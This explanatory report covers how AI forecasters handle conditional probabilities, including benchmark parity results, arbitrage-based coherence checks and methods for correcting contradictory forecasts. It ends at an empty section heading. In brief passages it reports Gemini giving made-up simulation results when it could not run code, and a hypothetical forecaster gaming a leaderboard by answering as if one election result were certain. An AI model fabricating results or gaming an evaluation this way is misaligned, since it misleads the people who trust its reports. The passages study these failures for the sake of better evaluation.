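# Conditional forecasts linking AI to biosecurity, regulation and geopolitics

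## Conditional forecasts, coherence and the current skill of AI forecasters

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Much of AI policy depends on such forecasts, because governments usually need to know what would follow if AI systems reached some level of skill, or if they passed a law to restrict those systems. Until recently these forecasts came from experts and prediction markets. They now also come from AI forecasters, which are language models that give probabilities for future events, usually using search tools and a set procedure.

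Forecasting whether a given AI capability, such as expert-level help with virology experiments, raises the yearly chance of a large epidemic requires several forecasts from different fields. The first is about AI, and estimates how likely systems are to have the capability by the year in question. Two more estimate how likely a large epidemic is in a year when AI systems have the capability and in a year when they don't. These require epidemiology and a fair amount of guesswork about who would misuse the help. A health ministry would probably plan around the overall chance of an epidemic, which can be calculated from these three forecasts.

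### The rules that tie the forecasts together

Write C for "AI systems have the capability" and E for "a large epidemic happens this year". P(E) is the unconditional probability of an epidemic, whatever happens with AI. P(E | C) is the conditional probability, the chance of an epidemic given that the capability exists. P(C and E) is the joint probability that both happen. The product rule links them:

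P(C and E) = P(C) × P(E | C)

An epidemic comes either with the capability or without it, so adding up the two cases gives the overall risk. This is the law of total probability:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI forecaster puts P(C) at 0.6, the epidemic risk with the capability at 2%, and the risk without it at 0.5%. The first case contributes 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% and the second 0.4 × 0.5% = 0.2%, so the overall risk must be 1.4%. If the same system puts the overall risk at 0.4% in a separate conversation, its forecasts are inconsistent, because the overall risk is a weighted average of the two conditional risks and must lie between 0.5% and 2% whatever the weight. The 0.4% figure is also lower than the 1.2% probability of an epidemic together with the capability, which is impossible because the overall risk includes that case.

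Other contradictions are harder to spot. An overall figure of 1% lies between the branches, but it would require P(C) to be one third, and the system's forecast was 0.6. Conditional probabilities are also easy to reverse by accident. P(C | E), the chance that the capability exists given that an epidemic has happened, is 1.2 / 1.4, or about 86%, while P(E | C) is only 2%.

### Coherence, accuracy and the Brier score

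A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, if event A has a 60% chance of happening, and event B has a 2% chance if A happens and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't, then the overall probability of B must be 1.4%. A forecaster who gave those first three numbers but put the overall probability of B at 0.4% would be incoherent. Researchers can measure incoherence by calculating the arbitrage profit, which is the gain a bettor could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities.

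Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives 60% for the capability, 40% for an epidemic with it, 10% without it and 28% overall obeys every rule above, but would be badly wrong about how often large epidemics occur. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes coherence, which is consistency with the axioms of probability or logic, from correspondence, which is agreement with the truth. A forecaster whose overall figure differs by a tenth of a percentage point from the one implied by their other estimates is strictly incoherent, but may still be very useful.

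The usual measure of correspondence is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For example, shortly before the 2026 US Senate vote in Iowa, the company Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning, while his chance on the prediction market Polymarket was 43%. Turek won, so the squared errors were 0.48² = 0.23 and 0.57² = 0.32. Over 16 races the averages were 0.086 and 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which counted the still undecided Alaska race for the Democrat.

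If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. For rare events, though, that term is tiny. If the true yearly epidemic risk were 1.4%, a forecaster who said 0.4% would do worse than one who said 1.4% by only 0.0001 per question on average. Telling the two apart with the usual statistical confidence would take roughly two thousand independent questions of the same kind, more than the record of yearly epidemics can provide.

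Conditional forecasts also can't be scored unless their condition is met. If the capability never arrives, there is no outcome to compare with P(E | C). On the invented numbers, the 2% forecast would go unscored four times in ten and the 0.5% forecast six times in ten, so no single year tests both. Scoring the joint probability instead doesn't solve this, because when the condition fails the joint event can't happen, whatever P(E | C) was.

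### Conditions and causes

The epidemic question was whether the capability *raises* the risk, and a pair of conditional forecasts doesn't quite answer that. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the gap with an election. Asked in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, a good forecaster might well say yes, since voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and the slump may continue. This is a conditional forecast, P(Y | X), where X is the victory and Y is the bad economy. A voter who wants to know what the Democrats would do to the economy needs an interventional forecast, P(Y | do(X)), which is the probability of Y if someone brought X about and left the rest of the situation alone. In this case, P(Y | do(X)) could be much lower than P(Y | X).

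The same gap could appear in the epidemic example. Years in which AI systems are good at virology are probably also years in which DNA synthesis is cheap, and part of the difference between 0.5% and 2% would then be due to cheap synthesis.

People at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, suggested to Alexander that forecasters might estimate the effect of X by including the background facts in the condition. A forecaster gives a separate probability for every combination of the facts that might matter, then compares branches that differ only in X. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 branches, which is too many to ask of a human panel, but an AI forecaster could cover them at modest cost. A common cause missing from the list of facts will still distort the comparison. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has yet measured how well it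 works.

### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

All of this matters more because the best AI forecasters are no longer poor at forecasting in general. The leading systems use one or more language models as part of a larger procedure. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, runs searches, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyze the reasoning and choose a final probability. Simpler systems use little more than a news summary and a prompt. The in-house bots at the forecasting platform Metaculus have to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes before they give a probability.

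FRI runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI forecasters as real questions resolve and compares them with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from time series such as stock prices or conflict counts, and half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still more accurate. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Earlier claims of parity rested mostly on backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. In *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus did not trust those claims, partly because later information leaks into the search results.

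The July 2026 results came from live questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system leads the AI entries. A test of whether it is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gives a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for two xAI entries are 0.16 and 0.15, and the p-value for one Google DeepMind entry is 0.14. All four are well above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting equality. Failing to reject equality does not establish it, and the Forecasting Research Institute says only that parity is likely. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

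Good Judgment objected within weeks. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main point is sound and FRI had partly conceded it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts in the comparison all come from a single exercise in July 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since, and FRI uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty that it says grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments had shown that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. Some of the "market questions", such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, also need little judgment about novel events.

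Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another worry that superforecasters raised in an FRI survey. New AI entries arrive every two weeks, and "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

A system can also do respectably on market questions by copying the recent market price that entrants see alongside each one. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes FRI's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

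Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. FRI's plain baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill on market questions came from seeing the price.

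This damages the field as a whole more than it damages the parity claim, because the superforecasters had the market prices too. They finished 4.67 points above the score for copying those prices, on only 57 resolved market questions, and Cassi's system finished 5.67 points above it. Both margins look real if only those two are tested, which is defensible because other people had singled them out beforehand. So the best AI system and the 2024 superforecasters seem to have improved on the market prices by about the same small amount.

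### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, avoids two of these problems. The professionals and the bots answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Typical questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. The organizers combine the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, then score the teams head-to-head on each question. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

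| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the top ten bots combined. With a p-value of 0.935, the gap could easily have gone the other way. Individual professionals still look a little stronger than individual bots, since four of the ten beat every bot, though nine had done so in the spring. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the top ten, the score fell to −12.08, about where the best bots had been two years earlier.

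FutureEval and ForecastBench have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, so it is fairly believable that AI systems roughly match human forecasters on ordinary questions, at least for the best systems and questions that resolve within months.

### Why parity on ordinary questions leaves conditional skill open

Neither contest has compared people and AI systems on conditional questions. The Metaculus (2026) rules for the summer tournament allowed only yes-or-no, numeric, discrete and multiple-choice questions. ForecastBench originally asked AI systems for the joint probability of pairs of events, but the human forecasters never saw those questions. According to ForecastBench (2025), the organizers filled in the human answers by treating the two events as independent. With the invented numbers above, that method would give a 0.6 × 1.4% = 0.84% chance of both the capability and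 the epidemic, while the stated conditional probabilities imply 1.2%. The method ignores the link between the events, which a conditional forecast is meant to capture.

The copying results are a problem here too, because hardly anyone trades on the chance of an epidemic given a particular AI capability. An AI forecaster that faces such a question therefore usually has no market price to copy. Without a price, the baseline models did barely better than a coin flip. They also had no news search, so a full system would presumably do better, but the ordinary leaderboards don't show by how much.

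A high rank can even hide bad habits in conditional forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical forecaster in 2023 that gives each candidate an even chance of winning the next US presidential election. It could still pick one candidate and answer every question about 2025 politics as if that candidate had won. Its scores would be superb if the guess was right and terrible if it was wrong, so this strategy has a better chance of topping a benchmark than reporting its actual uncertainty. The forecaster would be submitting probabilities conditional on one election result as its overall probabilities, and the leaderboard would not test its forecasts for the other result.

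De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI forecasters are now close to the best humans, but says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they still sometimes fail to apply probability correctly. Alexander reports that when FRI tested the models of about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI's experts expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. As of November 2026, they thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person.

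## Betting against a language model's probabilities

A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition never occurs, but anyone can still check whether it contradicts the same forecaster's other answers. This check doesn't depend on outcomes, so it can be done as soon as the forecaster answers, even for questions about 2035. The standard method treats each probability as the price of a bet and looks for bets that make money whatever happens.

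### How a contradiction becomes a sure profit

Suppose a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance will buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists.

If a single probability distribution produces all the prices, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every possible outcome would have a positive expected profit, so none exists. The converse, that incoherent prices always allow a sure win, has a geometric proof. The forecaster's probabilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the points for all coherent lists of probabilities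 fill a solid shape with flat sides. An incoherent list lies outside that shape, so a flat plane can separate the two. The tilt of the plane gives the stakes of a winning set of bets.

Conditional forecasts need one extra kind of ticket, which the seller refunds if the condition fails. Take the invented AI forecaster that gave 60% for an AI capability, 2% for an epidemic if the capability exists, and only 0.4% for an epidemic overall. A bettor could make three trades with it:

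- buy a ticket that pays $100 if there is an epidemic, for $0.40
- sell a ticket that pays $100 if there is an epidemic, refundable if the capability doesn't exist, for $2
- sell a ticket that pays $2 if the capability exists, for $1.20

| Outcome | Epidemic ticket | Refundable ticket | Capability ticket | Bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, epidemic | +$99.60 | −$98.00 | −$0.80 | +$0.80 |
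| Capability, no epidemic | −$0.40 | +$2.00 | −$0.80 | +$0.80 |
| No capability, epidemic | +$99.60 | $0 | +$1.20 | +$100.80 |
| No capability, no epidemic | −$0.40 | $0 | +$1.20 | +$0.80 |

The bettor makes at least 80 cents in every case. That is the difference, on a $100 ticket, between the stated overall risk of 0.4% and 1.2%, the lowest overall risk consistent with the other two forecasts.

### The first checks on conditional questions

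In December 2024, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automated test. They collected questions from forecasting platforms and generated others from news articles, then had language models combine them into logically related sets. The forecaster answered each question in a set separately. There were ten checks, including these four, where X, Y and Z are any events:

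- Negation: P(X) + P(not X) = 1
- Conjunction: P(X and Y) is no larger than P(X) or P(Y), and no smaller than 0 or P(X) + P(Y) − 1
- One-step conditional: P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(X and Y)
- Two-step conditional: P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z)

Real forecasts rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so the researchers needed to measure the size of a violation. They used two metrics. The arbitrage metric imagines a bettor trading against an automated market maker, which changes its price as the bettor buys. Moving the price of an event from p to q earns log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The metric is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee across the whole set. For the one-step conditional, write a for the product P(X) × P(Y | X) and c for the stated P(X and Y). The guaranteed profit is then

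−2 log( √(ac) + √((1 − a)(1 − c)) )

which is zero when a equals c. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores about 0.01 on the negation check, and Paleka and colleagues counted any set at or above 0.01 as a failure.

Their frequentist metric makes an allowance for noise. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster would break the rules slightly by chance. The metric divides the size of a violation by a measure of this chance variation. With p for P(X) and q for P(Y | X), the one-step conditional gives

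|pq − c| / √( pq[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] + c(1 − c) + 0.001 )

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A set fails above 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations for 400 simulated worlds.

By the arbitrage metric, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on platform questions and 52% on news questions. For one-step conditionals, it failed 41% of the checks on platform questions and 66% on news questions.

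Across the forecasters, arbitrage scores on the one-step conditional check had a correlation with Brier scores, a measure of accuracy, of 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The two-step check did nearly as well, at 0.78 and 0.75. The negation check was unreliable, at 0.60 and −0.36. One possible reason is that the conditional checks are harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and conjunction checks but fails the one-step conditional check, which would require it to give two events together a probability of 50% times 50%, or 25%.

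These correlations come from only eight models, some of which appear twice with different prompts. Stronger models may be better at both tasks, but that probably doesn't fully explain the correlations, because error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Still, consistency did not seem to cause accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to satisfy one rule, its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with the other rules.

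They also built 3,000 sets from questions about events up to 2028. The questions in one set are whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy, and whether both will happen. GPT-4o, prompted to reason before answering, failed 23% of the conjunction checks in this collection, 49% of the negation checks, and about two thirds of each of the two kinds of conditional check.

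### Finding the best bet against every forecast at once

A forecaster can pass several separate checks and still contradict itself across the full set of answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a study from September 2026, therefore search for the most profitable bet against all the answers together. They first list every outcome that the events can distinguish. For each event i and outcome j, M_ij is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's probability for event i is p_i, and the bettor's stake on it is b_i, which is negative for a bet against the event. The arbitrage profit is

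max over b of [ min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], subject to Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The bettor chooses the portfolio of bets with the best worst-case result, staking no more than one unit in total. Finding this portfolio is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly and exactly.

In their worked example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. It gave 0.8167 to the full range from −1 to 1. The two narrow ranges add up to only 0.7833, so the bettor buys a third of a unit on each of them and sells a third of a unit on the full range. These trades bring in

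(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 = 0.0111

The bettor keeps the 0.0111 whatever the return is. If the return is between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a unit and pays out the same amount. Otherwise, no ticket pays.

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the stated probabilities are from being coherent. The linear program has a paired problem, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual finds the coherent probabilities closest to the stated ones, where distance means the largest change to any single forecast. In the example, raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering that of the full range by 0.0111 removes the contradiction. An arbitrage profit of 0.01 therefore means that the forecaster could become coherent without changing any forecast by more than one percentage point.

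### Large differences in coherence, small ones in accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns because the logical relations between the questions are certain, and no language model has to write combined questions that might not quite match the individual ones. They picked 50 trading dates in late 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, the models received the previous 60 daily returns, usually without the company's name. They then answered 14 questions about whether the next day's return would fall in a particular one of four ranges or a particular combination of them. In the basic version, the model answered each question in a new session. Across all versions of the experiment, 15 models gave 365,100 answers.

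GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. A bettor could still guarantee a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least 1% on six. Rounding could explain no more than 0.005%. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199. Making its answers coherent would typically require moving at least one forecast by about 20 percentage points.

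The best and worst models differed in coherence by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The task probably explains much of this contrast, because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these questions. Good models therefore had little room to outperform the others. Accuracy could vary much more on questions where research improves forecasts.

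The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models were usually more accurate. Some models' training data extended past late 2025, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would look both accurate and coherent. But every Brier score was near 0.2, so memorization can't have helped much.

GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when it also had to forecast combinations of events. Andrews and Sarkar gave it the histories of two stocks and asked about each stock alone, then about the sixteen possible combinations, such as a sharp fall in both. Adding the combinations raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average in the basic version. Part of this increase is automatic, because extra forecasts can't lower a bettor's profit. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of forecasts at eight and changed only how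 they were related. In some sets, four joint forecasts had to add up to one of the single-stock forecasts, while in others the joint forecasts were spread out so that no such equation applied. The arbitrage profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison for two days, so contradictions increased with the number of logical links even when the number of questions stayed the same.

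### Headlines and phone batteries

Naming the company in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts slightly less coherent, and adding a real news headline about the company made them much less coherent. This is a problem for AI forecasters that search the web, because they read dozens of headlines before answering. A headline could still improve accuracy while reducing coherence, for instance if the model applies the news to one question but not to the next.

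Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. The researchers added notes such as "I had coffee this morning" or "My phone battery is at 70%", and most of them significantly increased the contradictions. The worst notes raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold. One of the most harmful was a remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. An anchor like this would cause contradictions if it pulled every answer toward the same number, since an event and its opposite can't both have a 70% chance.

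Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so its contradictions mostly persisted from run to run. Asking all 14 questions in a single request worked far better, reducing the arbitrage profit to about the level of rounding error.

### Separate chats and one chat

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern in October on real forecasting questions from ForecastBench. They wrote variants of the questions for 30 scenarios. Ten tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, ten tested whether harder thresholds get lower probabilities, and ten tested whether a reworded question gets the same answer. They tested three models, either in a separate chat for each question or in one continuing chat.

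In separate chats, most combinations of model and test produced contradictions in more than half of the scenarios. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. It also gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".

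When the models had access to their previous answers, Gemini's failure rate dropped to 10% and Google's newer Gemma 4 failed only one scenario in 30. Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5, which has no reasoning mode, also did much better. The absolute rates should be interpreted with some care because Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small. They would count a pair of answers adding up to 101% as a failure, although it would pass Paleka and colleagues' test.

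Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the basic rules of probability but don't represent the world consistently across conversations. That seems plausible, but within a single chat a model can also subtract its first answer from 1 without working out the second question separately. The two answers then agree, but both depend on which question came first. An organization that asks everything in one chat should probably repeat the exercise with the questions in a different order.

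The ForecastBench test covered only three models, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of a newer model generation. Filbry and colleagues studied reasoning and code use in two other tasks, where a model had to update its probabilities as evidence arrived. The tasks were the game Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld, an invented laboratory in which the model receives measurements and gives probabilities for eight types of protein. The researchers wrote the laboratory's rules, so they could calculate the correct answers.

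Without reasoning, models from several generations, including recent ones, made large errors. In one small example where the correct probability was 0.967, Gemma 4 gave 0.643 without reasoning and exactly 0.967 with it. A harder version could not be solved by formula. Gemini correctly chose simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results, giving 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

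Current systems can calculate conditional probabilities when a problem supplies all the inputs, but in a question about AI and epidemics, obtaining those inputs is the hard part.

### Applying the tests to AI, epidemics and policy

None of these experiments used questions that link AI capabilities to biosecurity, and such questions give a bettor far fewer related forecasts to exploit. Four ranges of a stock's return produce 14 related forecasts. The epidemic example starts with three: the chance of the capability, the risk with it and the risk without it. These three can't contradict each other, because any three numbers between 0 and 1 describe a possible distribution. A contradiction can appear only if the model also gives a figure that these three determine, such as the overall risk or the joint probability.

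Even then, the test does not measure the strength of the link. Forecasts that put the epidemic risk at 1.4% with the capability, without it and overall would yield an arbitrage profit of zero. They would also imply that the capability carries no information about epidemics, which is the point in dispute.

Most of these measures also make serious contradictions between small probabilities look trivial. Suppose an AI forecaster gives 60% for the capability, 2% for an epidemic given that capability, and 0.4% for both. The last figure should be 1.2%, three times as high. These forecasts score about 0.002 on the arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues, a fifth of the level that counts as a failure, and also pass the group's frequentist test. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite fails, though few people planning for epidemics would consider that the worse mistake.

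The difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), between two small probabilities depends mostly on their ratio. Between 0.4% and 1.2% it is 1.1. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, uses log-odds to test whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability when they have to infer a hidden variable from records in the prompt. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, deviated from the law by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds. That is two or three percentage points near a probability of 50%, and about a fifth of a point near 2%. Longer reasoning did not go with better coherence. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

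This is encouraging for conditional forecasting, but the models in Potash's test were given all the relevant records. A forecast linking AI to public health might instead come from several specialized agents, one for AI progress, one for epidemiology and one for regulation. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) proves that individually coherent agents are guaranteed to be coherent together only if no logical rule connects their questions. In one example, four agents each estimated the chance that the largest IPO of a US AI startup in 2026 would come from a different sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 2.5 instead of 1.

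Better models reduced this problem but did not remove it. When Kotawala mixed answers from four frontier models, 98% of the combined sets were still incoherent, although their average distance from coherence was 39% smaller than with mid-tier models. Telling the specialists about the rule and showing them each other's answers also helped, but all 20 sets in that test remained incoherent. The sets were lists of mutually exclusive outcomes, for which the rule is easy to state. With conditional forecasts, someone first has to notice that the epidemiologist's estimate of overall risk depends on the AI specialist's estimate.

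Causal forecasts give a bettor even less to exploit. If an AI forecaster puts the epidemic risk at 2% when the capability exists, coherence hardly restricts its forecast of the risk if someone *brought the capability about*. Suppose the capability has a 60% chance of arising, and bringing it about changes nothing in cases where it would have arisen anyway. This second, interventional forecast could then be anything from 1.2% to 41.2% without a contradiction. Potash could test interventional forecasts more strictly because the invented problems came with exact answers and a rule for averaging over the common cause. For real epidemics, people disagree about what the common causes are.

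The main advantage of these tests is that they work even when the outcome may never be known. Andrews and Sarkar demonstrated this by asking about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, assuming the company was still listed. Arbitrage profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, between three and four times the profit for next-day forecasts. But all the forecasts in each set shared the same condition, so Andrews and Sarkar did not compare forecasts under different conditions or ask how likely the company was to stay listed.

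There is also no evidence yet that coherence correlates with accuracy over such long periods. The existing correlations come from questions that resolved within months or from the next day's stock prices.

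## Correcting contradictory forecasts

When two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning an election by at least one percentage point at 40%, and by at least five points at 50%. Any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Either raising the first to 50% or lowering the second to 40% would remove the contradiction.

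### Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts

Projection replaces the stated probabilities with the closest coherent ones, usually those with the smallest sum of squared changes. It treats both forecasts alike, so in the election example both become 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast goes from exactly right to five points too high, while the second improves from 20 points too high to 15.

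The total error fell in both cases, which reflects a general result. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement with a lower total penalty whatever happens. For squared errors, projection finds such a replacement. Coherent forecasts fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and moving from outside the shape to its nearest point brings the forecasts closer to every corner.

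| Election result | Total squared error, 40% and 50% | Total squared error, 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5 points or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by 1 to 5 points | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Any other result | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The guaranteed gain is only 0.005 and applies only to the total for the two questions. If the candidate loses, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.16 to about 0.20, so someone who cares only about that question has no guarantee of a gain.

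Projection is older than language models. Osherson and Vardi proposed it for combining the forecasts of human experts, who also contradict themselves and often answer different questions. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, reports that projection made the experts' forecasts more accurate on real data. An exact projection can take an impractical amount of computing when many events have complicated logical links, so the paper's algorithm repeatedly corrects small groups of related forecasts instead.

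Squared distance is a poor choice for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a year without a serious outbreak, 48% to a year with a moderate one and 2% to a year with a large epidemic. These add up to 120%. The closest forecasts by squared distance that add up to 100% are 61%, 39% and 0%, which rules out a large epidemic. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) examines a different distance, based on a scoring rule that penalizes forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. For a list of alternatives like this one, minimizing this distance shifts every forecast by the same amount in log-odds. This gives about 61%, 38% and 1.3%, which seems much more sensible.

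### An earlier attempt with language models

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which generates questions related to the one it has to answer, forecasts each of them, and uses the most profitable bet against the answers to calculate a corrected forecast. They tested it with GPT-4o mini on questions from news articles. Four rounds of correcting the forecasts for events and their opposites cut failures on the check for such pairs from 43% to 9%. But the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and failures on the one-step conditional check, which tests the product rule, rose from 88% to 96%.

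Corrections based on the law of total probability worked better. The Brier score improved to about 0.171, and the average violation on the conditional check fell by about a third after four rounds. Paleka and colleagues didn't consider this clear evidence of a benefit. They also avoided feeding the system's output back into itself with the conditional rules, because the system would then have to forecast expressions like "X given (Y given Z)", which have no meaning in probability theory.

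### Training a model to read the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues, who work at Bridgewater AIA Labs and MIT, use information that projection ignores. An AI forecaster usually gives reasons with each probability. In the election example, one forecast might rest on the party's internal politics and the other on polls and the economy, and a model that reads both might be able to tell which is better supported. Their method has three steps:

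1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes variants of the original question. These are its opposite, a series of nested versions (such as winning by 1, 5 or 10 points) and, where possible, a partition, which is a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The average set has about seven questions, including the original.
2. GPT-5.1 researches and forecasts each question separately, and writes down its reasoning. Its search tool excludes pages published after the question's release date and blocks prediction markets, so it can't simply look up a market price.
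3. A smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions in the set with their probabilities and reasoning, then answers "yes" or "no" to one of them. The revised forecast is the probability that the model assigns to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This step is repeated for every question in the set.

The third step doesn't force the answers to be coherent. Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the small model to minimize a loss with three terms:

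L = 0.33 × L_Brier + 0.34 × L_proximity + 0.33 × L_consistency

- L_Brier is the Brier score of the revised forecasts, for the original questions only.
- L_proximity is the mean squared difference between the revised forecasts and GPT-5.1's forecasts, for all questions.
- L_consistency averages the violations of the rules. An event with probability p and its opposite with probability q contribute (p + q − 1)², and a partition contributes (Σp − 1)². A nested series contributes five times the average amount by which a narrower event's probability exceeds that of the next wider one.

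The last two terms don't depend on outcomes, so the model can also learn from generated questions that nobody will ever resolve.

### Large gains in consistency, smaller ones in accuracy

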